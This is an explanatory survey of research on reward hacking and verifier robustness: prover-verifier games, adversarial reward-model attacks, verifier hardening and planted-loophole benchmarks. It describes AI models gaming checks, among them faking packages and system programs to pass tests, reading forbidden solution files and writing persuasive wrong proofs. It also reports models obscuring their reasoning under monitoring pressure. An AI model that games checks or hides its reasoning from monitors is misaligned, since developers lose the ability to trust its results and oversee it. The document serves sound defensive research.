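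OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a problem about the age of Shawna's father. He is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the answer is 45. In one round, the sneaky prover claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. In a later round, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and correctly multiplied that by 5 to get 75. The table below shows invented verifier scores for four solutions, with an average score of 1. For simplicity, it applies both roles' rewards to the same group.

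| Solution | Score | V′ | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, answer 45 | 3 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong age for Shawna, answer 75 | 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Muddled, answer 45 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| False multiplication, answer 36 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful role learns to write the clear solution, and the muddled one loses reward even though it is correct. In the sneaky role, the model learns to write the solution that reaches 75. The verifier trains on that solution in the next round, with the label "wrong". If its score falls from 2 to −2, the group average drops to 0 and V′ to −2, so the same solution now gets a reward of −1.

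A simpler reward worked less well. It equalled the verifier's score when the solution was right or wrong as instructed, and a fixed penalty otherwise. The two roles quickly developed different styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. Under this reward, a small classifier could still easily tell the roles apart in late rounds. Under the main reward, it could tell them apart by the end of the first round but was close to chance in the last.

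### Results on school mathematics

To measure the verifier's resistance, the researchers trained new provers solely to attack it, using three rewards. Attacks took more steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. When the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4.

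In the main human study, 75 raters made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution. Over successive rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end they judged them about as well as the starting model's solutions, although the trained prover solved many more problems. When training rewarded only correct answers, the solutions grew longer, tackled each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI reports that raters made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised solutions.

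The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge is much weaker. Raters' accuracy on them fell from round to round in a pilot study, but the study had ten raters, who judged the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could explain part of the decline, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. The evidence that the flaws became subtler is somewhat better. GPT-4 rated the average passage of a sneaky solution as increasingly valid, but still found at least one bad passage.

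The helpful prover's solutions were clearer but less accurate than those of a model rewarded for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call the *legibility tax*. Its accuracy improved only half as much. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two accuracies as 60 and 80 per cent, which would mean that the starting model solved about 40 per cent of the problems. The tax might be smaller in a fairer comparison, since developers could stop the correctness-only training early and accept a less accurate but more readable model.

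The verifier's size also mattered. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and produced repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues did not tune the settings separately for each size, so either failure might be due to the settings rather than the size. If the size limits are real, developers would have to choose the capability gap between verifier and prover carefully, but they cannot choose the gap between people and a future model.

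### Why this does not yet solve oversight

The method needs true answers at every stage, to train the verifier and to reward both roles. A developer who has those answers can already check which solutions are right, so the verifier is useful for making solutions readable and, if its skill carries over, for judging problems without known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope the skill will transfer, but they trained on a single dataset and did not test this. School maths is also an easy test of human oversight, because the raters could have solved the problems themselves with more time.

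The attacks do not establish soundness either. They used new rewards, but the attackers came from the same model family and also learned by reinforcement learning. The researchers describe their set of attacks as far from complete. A verifier that holds up for 8,000 steps might fail after 80,000, or against a stronger attacker. The formal definition covers only provers of the same kind, not stronger ones, so developers would have to repeat the process for each more capable model.

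By design, the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people. As with Alice and Bob in debate training, the two roles share all their parameters, so developers cannot release the helpful prover without the sneaky one. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and the researchers think sharing parameters with the sneaky prover may be the cause.

Learning to fool an evaluator on one task may also change how a model behaves on others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a "Hacker" to exploit the evaluation of code and found that it also became more sycophantic, although they had not rewarded sycophancy. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training powerful provers to persuade could lead to the manipulation of people. Using two separate models would let a developer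 keep the sneaky one private and use its realistic errors to train critics. But a verifier might then more easily tell the two models apart by style.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

In the original game, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day compare this with protocols in which the players exchange several messages. As with debate, complexity theory describes which problems each protocol could handle with ideal players.

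| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Problems covered in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prover–verifier game | One | One message | NP |
| Debate | Two, opposed | Several turns | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Several turns | PSPACE |
| Two-prover interactive proof | Two, kept apart | Several turns | NEXP, where solutions may be too long for the verifier to read |

Questions can help because the prover cannot prepare for them. One of Hammond and Adam-Day's tasks was to decide whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their nodes. The verifier can pick a random node in one network and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. With a single prover, verifiers that could ask questions learned to do this almost perfectly. The original game, debate and the two-prover version did not improve performance on the task. They explain that the original game leaves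 no room for questions and that the strategy is harder to learn with two provers. In theory a second prover should still help, because the verifier can cross-examine provers that cannot communicate with each other.

In their larger experiment, a verifier judged whether Python programs met their specifications. Half the programs were correct human solutions, and the rest had a subtle bug that GPT-4o-mini had inserted, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier, and the two trained together for eight rounds. Every protocol beat a verifier trained alone, and the two kinds of interactive proof did best, with accuracy about 11 per cent higher. The two-prover version also had the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts.

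Part of that advantage may come from a weak baseline. The training method kept only examples that the verifier had judged correctly, so a verifier that started out rejecting most programs learned to reject even more. When Hammond and Adam-Day sometimes replaced the verifier's guess with the true label, the verifier trained alone became much more accurate, while the effect on the other protocols' average accuracy was small and mixed. The change also reduced consistent misjudgements under every protocol, especially debate. The ranking of protocols therefore depends on the training method, and two tasks are too few to show which protocol is best.

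### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could write it up, and Kim and Lee tried this. They trained a solver only for correctness, then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it received the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

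The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems from an enlarged version of GSM8K, accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so accuracy hardly changed. The large gap between this result and the ordinary game's is less informative. Kim and Lee's version of that game achieved 27 per cent of the solver's improvement (12.7 of 47.4 points), compared with about half in OpenAI's experiment. They acknowledge that their prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of the loss.

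It is also unclear whether the translations are easier to check, which is the reason for accepting the tax. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and better structured, but did not test them on people. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which is encouraging, but the evidence covers only two rounds.

Separating the solver from the translator creates a new problem when the solver is wrong, because a faithful translator must then present a wrong answer. At equilibrium the verifier would reject that answer. To discourage persuasive errors in practice, Kim and Lee penalised translations that scored above average when the solver's answer was wrong. Even a perfect translation shows only that the answer is right, not how the solver found it. That is enough for a maths problem, but not for an overseer who wants to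 know an agent's real reasons for an action.

### Reward models trained on their own failures

Ordinary RLHF has no true answers to tell an attacker which responses are bad. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model instead. At the chip company NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, they trained an attacking policy to write responses that the target model scores highly and the second model scores poorly. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's, the attacker earns

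R₁ − λR₂

as long as R₁ is above the average for normal responses, and a lower reward otherwise. With λ at 10, a response that scores +1 with the target and −1 with the other model earns 11, while one that scores +1 with both earns −9. The attacker therefore has little reason to write good responses.

The policy found different flaws in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human raters, who judged about 50 pairs of responses for each model, confirmed that the attack worked in 79 to 100 per cent of cases. Training a policy on the target reward model for too long fooled that model in only about a fifth of cases.

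To repair a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with a normal response marked as better than an adversarial one. They then retrained the reward model and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

Policies trained with the ordinary reward model peaked at about 80 steps. Those trained with the repaired one kept improving for two to three times as many steps, which puts their peak somewhere between 160 and 240. In a simulation that used a larger reward model as the ground truth, the repair made the best policy only slightly better. The repair therefore mainly postponed over-optimisation, and it took about three times as much compute. A developer who could detect the peak and stop there would gain much less from it.

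The repair also seems limited. A third round brought almost no further gain, and adding many more adversarial examples made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike. The attack looks for disagreement between the two reward models, so it cannot find a flaw they share. The improvement also barely shows on the standard benchmark RewardBench, where the repaired model scored 84.0 and the ordinary one 83.3.

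Later work had similar results. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several kinds of adversarial training and used the resulting reward models to train Llama policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Compared with policies trained with an ordinary reward model, these policies tended to stay closer to their starting point, and a language model judge preferred the responses of the larger one. Raising the strength of the adversarial training from medium to high did not significantly change the judge's preferences. The judge may have missed errors that it shares with the reward models, since they are also language models.

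Beigi and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and train an "Auditor" to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activity, while a "Hacker" searches for new ones. An Auditor trained on one kind of task also helped suppress exploits on others, so it depends less on having seen each exploit beforehand. But the Auditor is also an evaluator, and a policy might learn to fool it too.

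## Auditing and repairing the evaluator, and limiting the pressure on it

Developers can look for an evaluator's flaws before training starts, repair the ones they find, and limit how much training pushes the policy to exploit the rest.

The easiest way to search for flaws in an evaluator is *fuzzing*, in which software generates large numbers of odd answers and records which ones the evaluator accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing every automatic checker before training, comparing a permissive version with a stricter one, and inspecting the answers on which they disagree. In its experiments with mathematics, code and structured tool calls, optimising against checkers with realistic bugs produced answers that earned high rewards but were often incorrect. Widely used benchmarks also contain such bugs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and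 colleagues, 2026) reports Rajan's 2026 finding that 28.5 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified accept an incorrect program.

### Auditing against an exact oracle

An audit compares the evaluator's scores with the truth, which usually takes a lot of work to establish. Arunkumar and colleagues chose a task where software can compute it. The model must explain which features of an AI agent's request led an access policy to allow or block it. The policy is a list of rules based on ten features, such as the user's role and whether a message contains personal data. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all.

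A set of features is a *sufficient reason* if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever the other features are. It is *minimal* if every feature in it is necessary. The researchers' *oracle* is a program that lists every minimal sufficient reason for a decision. Precision, P, is the share of the features cited in an explanation that belong to at least one of these reasons. Recall, R, is the share of the best-matching reason that the explanation covers. The true reward is

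2PR / (P + R)

minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision.

The researchers then built seven kinds of flawed evaluator. One scored only sufficiency, or how far the cited features settle the decision. A policy can satisfy it by padding, because nearly all the features taken together are bound to settle the decision. In one late explanation, the policy cited eight features, of which only three mattered. Precision was 3/8 and recall was 1, so the true reward was 0.55, but the flawed evaluator gave the explanation a perfect 1.

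To audit each evaluator before training, they gave it explanations of known quality, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones. They measured its *selection error*, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations (a tie counts as half), and its bias, the average difference between its score and the true reward. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against each evaluator for 150 steps, starting from a true reward of 0.73. Where the table gives two results, each comes from a separate run.

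| Evaluator used in training | Selection error | Bias | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact oracle | 0 | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.21 | +0.19 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Recall only | 0.19 | +0.05 | 0.69 |
| Decision only | 0.45 | +0.16 | 0.71 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Policy with one rule missing | 0.07 | −0.08 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language model judge | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.87 |

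The policy learned to pad its explanations under both the sufficiency and recall evaluators, since neither penalises irrelevant features. Under the decision-only evaluator, nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the answers in a group scored 1 and the policy learned nothing. A developer would have seen a perfect score while the explanations got slightly worse, even though the policy was not exploiting anything. A short pilot run can reveal such tied scores before the full run.

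The audit results were a better guide to one outcome than the researchers' informal expectations. The audit showed that the judge ranked explanations well, and the policy trained with that judge did about as well as those trained with the oracle. The researchers had expected the policy to exploit the judge, because the judge scored the untrained model's explanations too highly (0.88 on average, compared with a true 0.73).

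Arunkumar and colleagues advise developers to prefer a pessimistic evaluator to an optimistic one if they must choose, because optimistic evaluators did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error. That figure counts only the training steps in which the policy learned something, and without this adjustment the pessimistic evaluators' advantage largely disappears. The sufficiency evaluator and the one with random errors had similar selection errors, and both left the true reward about 0.2 below the oracle's result. Selection error is therefore a better reason to reject an evaluator than the direction of its bias.

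The size of the damage is hard to predict. When the researchers repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with different software and settings, the loss ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. None of the explanations they tested accounts for the difference. In one model, better preparation before reinforcement learning raised the loss from 0.02 to 0.09. A flaw does more damage once a policy is skilled enough to use it, consistent with the earlier finding that exposure depends on the policy as well as the evaluator.

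The audit revealed the padding problem because the researchers had included padded explanations. Without them, the sufficiency evaluator could have done well. Most developers also have no oracle, so experts would have to rank the test answers, and the audit would miss any errors the experts share with the evaluator.

### Repairing flaws with a weaker model

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, searched for flaws in task checks by telling three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work at a computer's command line. The models had to pass each task's check without doing the task or seeing the checking code. The models found 3,632 exploits across 409 task environments (22 per cent). A judge separated the exploits from honest solutions, and the researchers found no mistakes when they reviewed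 the first 49 environments with a confirmed exploit.

One task asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Models passed the check by installing fake packages, running a fake process, and replacing a system program with one that printed the three resolutions. Blocking any one of these exploits would have left the other two. The remaining 78 per cent of environments may also be unsafe, because each model made a limited number of attempts.

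Zeng and colleagues then automated the repairs:

1. Software moves the verifier into a separate environment and copies across only the files it needs for grading.
2. A "hacker" model reads the verifier's code and tries to pass the check without doing the task.
3. A "fixer" model studies the exploit and changes the verifier or the list of files.
4. The system accepts the change only if a reviewer model approves it, known honest solutions still pass, and a model starting afresh can still solve the task.

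Steps 2 to 4 repeat up to 15 times. For two of the benchmarks, Terminal Bench and SETA, the relatively weak GPT-5.6-Luna did the repairs. Three stronger models then attacked the repaired versions. The table gives the share of attempts by one of them, Claude Opus 5, that succeeded.

| Benchmark and type of attempt | Original | After separation | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench, honest | 93% | 94% | 91% |
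| Terminal Bench, attack without the verifier's code | 70% | 30% | 12% |
| Terminal Bench, attack with the code | 99% | 96% | 63% |
| SETA, honest | 95% | 96% | 90% |
| SETA, attack without the code | 90% | 63% | 35% |
| SETA, attack with the code | 99% | 95% | 74% |

A weaker model can therefore make a verifier much harder for a stronger one to exploit, at an API cost of about $1.50 per task. The hacker's access to the code mattered a great deal. When the hacker lacked that access during the repair, Opus 5 could still exploit the repaired Terminal Bench verifiers in 91 per cent of attempts if it was given the code.

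Repairing in rounds also exposed flaws that a single repair would have missed. On one task, the hacker disabled a library function that the tests used to compare results. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, the hacker overwrote it, and the fixer then put the comparisons directly into the tests. Later exploits skipped tests or ended the program early.

After the repairs, the three strong models' success rates on honest work stayed within about 2 percentage points of the original on Terminal Bench and fell by 4 to 8 points on SETA. A fixer that only has to stop exploits can succeed by rejecting good work, so the validation in step 4 was essential. Without it, Opus 5's honest success rate on Terminal Bench dropped to 71 per cent.

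Nobody has yet tested these repaired verifiers in reinforcement learning, where a policy makes far more than the three attempts per task allowed in this evaluation. An exploit that works in 1 per cent of attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, and training then makes it more common. When Opus 5 had the verifier's code, it still exploited 72 per cent of the Terminal Bench tasks at least once in three attempts. A developer can hide the code, but a policy may learn how the verifier behaves from its rewards.

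### Planting loopholes

Planted loopholes are one way to measure how often models would use the flaws that remain after repair. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added a folder named "admin" to each of 89 tasks. The folder contained the task's solution and tests, and software logged any access to them. The researchers ran five models on every task with each of five different instructions, 2,225 runs in total.

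With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34 per cent of runs. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions lowered this to 16 per cent, and an instruction not to access solutions or tests lowered it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 48 per cent of runs with no warning and 60 per cent with the general warning. When told not to read the folder, it still did so in 16 per cent of runs. The general warning is the most realistic test, because developers cannot warn a model against a specific loophole that nobody has found.

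The log reliably records access, but access is not always cheating. The notice in the folder, as printed in the paper, explains what the files are for but does not forbid reading them. Half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of a run, when an agent is often still looking around. In one unwarned run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. Access is clearer evidence of misconduct in runs that specifically prohibited it.

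A model's cheating rate on planted loopholes is also a poor guide to how often it cheats in other ways. Roth and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, because the log records only exploits that involve the folder. When they tested four of the models on two other benchmarks, all four cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench, but on at most 2 per cent of those in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted loopholes and least often on ImpossibleBench.

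Testing an audit with planted flaws has the same limitation. Auditors who find 18 of 20 planted flaws can be assumed to find 90 per cent of all flaws only if the real flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones. The planted flaws are probably easier to find, because people can plant only the flaws they think of.

### Limiting optimisation

When flaws remain in the evaluator, developers can try to keep the policy from exploiting them. In RLHF, they usually add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting from the starting model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and Kwa and colleagues showed that it guarantees little if the reward has rare, enormous errors. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that RLVR often uses little or no KL penalty.

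In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a more basic limit for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The training record contains every prompt, answer and verdict, and the policy's probabilities and gradients, but no other information about correctness.

Suppose the policy produces two kinds of answer, X and Y, and the verifier accepts both. In one case X is right and Y is wrong, and in the other the reverse is true. Training proceeds identically in both cases and leaves the same record. An adjustment based on this record that makes Y rarer and preserves X therefore helps in the first case and does harm in the second. No adjustment based only on this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. This includes drift penalties, which depend only on the policy and the verifier.

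For the same reason, a developer can't decide when to stop training early from the acceptance rate alone, and also needs to know what share of the accepted answers are wrong. If the evaluator accepts a share p of answers and a share q of those are wrong, accuracy is p(1 − q). Suppose acceptance rises from 50 to 80 per cent between steps 100 and 200, and q is 10 per cent at step 100. If q stays at 10 per cent, accuracy rises from 45 to 72 per cent and the developer should continue. If q rises to 60 per cent, accuracy falls to 32 per cent and the developer should have stopped.

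The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't rule out useful warning signs. A person who notices that the answers have shrunk to a single bracket knows something is wrong, because they know what a correct answer looks like. That knowledge may not be enough to recognise subtle errors.

Another approach, proposed by Coste and colleagues in 2023, is to train several reward models and combine their scores conservatively, for example by taking the lowest, as MiniMax later did with its proof verifiers. Later that year Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the models share some errors. Panels of language model judges have since shown the same weakness.

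*MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a method that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2025, instead limits planning across several steps. Suppose an agent writes tests and then a program, and earns a reward if the program passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits writing the tests with that reward, so the agent can learn to write easy ones. Under MONA, an overseer rewards each step by how useful it seems for the future, and the eventual outcome does not affect that reward, so easy tests earn nothing unless the overseer approves of them.

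MONA can therefore discourage a multi-step exploit even if the overseer would not recognise the finished result as one. But the overseer must still judge each step correctly, and a single misleading step can win approval. The method may also prevent the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. This is a serious drawback if developers are training the agent in the hope that it will find better strategies than people can.

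### Using a limited number of reliable checks

If the training record isn't enough, developers need outside information about correctness. Moya and colleagues get it by auditing a sample of accepted answers, then use the results to correct the training update. In their experiments with a language model, this reduced accepted wrong answers and raised correctness.

Reliable checks take a lot of resources, so it matters which answers developers check and how they penalise exploits. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, using Qwen3-4B on programming problems. The model could pass the less reliable check by supplying its own test function, which the grader ran. A full set of tests served as the reliable check. At the start of the experiment, 24 per cent of the model's answers were exploits.

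An accepted answer earned 3.5 and a failed one 0.5. One method checked each accepted answer with a probability of about a third and changed the reward of a detected exploit to −2.5. An exploit then earned an average of

0.67 × 3.5 + 0.33 × (−2.5) = 1.5

which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. On problems that the policy could not solve, cheating therefore remained the better choice. In all three runs, exploits still made up 46 to 56 per cent of answers late in training.

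Li and colleagues got much better results by checking whole groups of answers, starting with the groups in which the simpler check had accepted the fewest. An undetected exploit does the most damage in those groups, because group weighting gives more weight to an accepted answer when few others pass. With the same penalty, this method brought exploits close to zero within about ten steps and needed about half as many checks.

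The size of the penalty also mattered. If all the accepted answers in a group are exploits and each gets 0.5, the same reward as an ordinary failure, all 16 rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. A reward of −2.5 is as far below 0.5 as the original 3.5 is above it, so it exactly reverses the original weights and pushes the policy away from the exploits.

A larger penalty can make random checks effective too. In a second environment, Li and colleagues increased the penalty to make up for exploits the checks missed. Exploits declined, but the policies ended 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than those trained with the targeted method. In all these experiments, the researchers trained small models for only 40 steps and assumed that the reliable check's errors don't depend on the policy. A policy that learned to fool that check too would avoid the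 penalty.

### Training rules modelled on a legal system

A proposal from August 2026 combines many such defences in a set of institutions resembling a legal system. Its premise is that a policy facing an impossible task or a broken verifier can earn reward only by cheating. The proposal would therefore give the policy a right to appeal with checkable evidence, such as proof that a necessary file is missing.

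After each task, the policy would also report any cheating in a separate "confession", with its own reward for honesty. A verifier with a library of past exploits would independently look for cheating. If the confession and the verifier disagreed, a more expensive verifier would decide, and the hardest cases would go to a person. Random audits would cover some of the cases where neither reported cheating.

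The right of appeal has the strongest rationale, because it gives the policy an alternative to cheating and tells developers which tasks are broken.

The policy would state the probability, r, that its appeal will succeed, and a penalty for inaccurate predictions would discourage frivolous appeals. The penalty would be (1 − r)² if the appeal succeeds and r² if it fails. If the real chance of success is 30 per cent, the policy minimises its average penalty by stating 0.3 rather than a higher number. But the penalty rewards accurate predictions of the appeal judge's decision, whether or not that decision is correct. If the judge accepts persuasive false appeals, a well-calibrated policy will predict that they succeed.

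Random audits are essential for measuring errors that both the verifier and the confession miss, because nothing else reveals them. They are much less effective at deterring cheating. With the rewards in Li and colleagues' programming experiment, auditing 1 per cent of answers would require a penalty of almost −300 to make cheating unprofitable on average. Group-based training may not even apply such a penalty in full, because no answer in a group of 16 can have a weight below −3.75, however low its reward. If four of the 16 answers are exploits and the rest are failures, each exploit would still have an average weight of about +1.6, so training would continue to reinforce it.

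The proposal also assumes that the verifier and the confession make partly independent errors. But a confession can report only problems the policy has detected, so it adds little when the policy writes a convincing but wrong proof without detecting the mistake. The proposal states that the system depends on its final judges and cannot eliminate reward hacking. The system is meant to make cheating harder than doing the task, which seems achievable for software tasks with checkable evidence, although nobody has tested the complete system. For open research questions, the final judge may be unable to tell a sound answer from a persuasive one.

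### Checks to keep out of the reward

Any check that affects the reward becomes part of what the policy optimises. When Zhou used a panel's verdict as the reward, for example, the policy learned to fool the panel. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, carries the same risk. In 2025, Baker and colleagues saw models obscure their reasoning under strong training pressure. OpenAI's practice in September 2026 was to hide the reasoning from graders.

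Keeping a test out of the reward protects the test only partly if developers use it to choose between models. Picking the best of 50 training runs by their scores on a hidden test is best-of-N selection with N = 50, and it favours runs that happen to exploit the test's errors. The resulting pressure is much weaker than the pressure from training on the test directly, but it accumulates if developers use the same test for years.

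Developers therefore have to divide their reliable labels between improving the reward and measuring the result. Suppose a developer can afford expert verdicts on 2,000 answers. If it used all of them to correct the reward, it would have no independent way to check whether the corrections worked. If it set aside 400, it could measure an accuracy of 60 per cent to within about 5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a large drop but not a slow decline.
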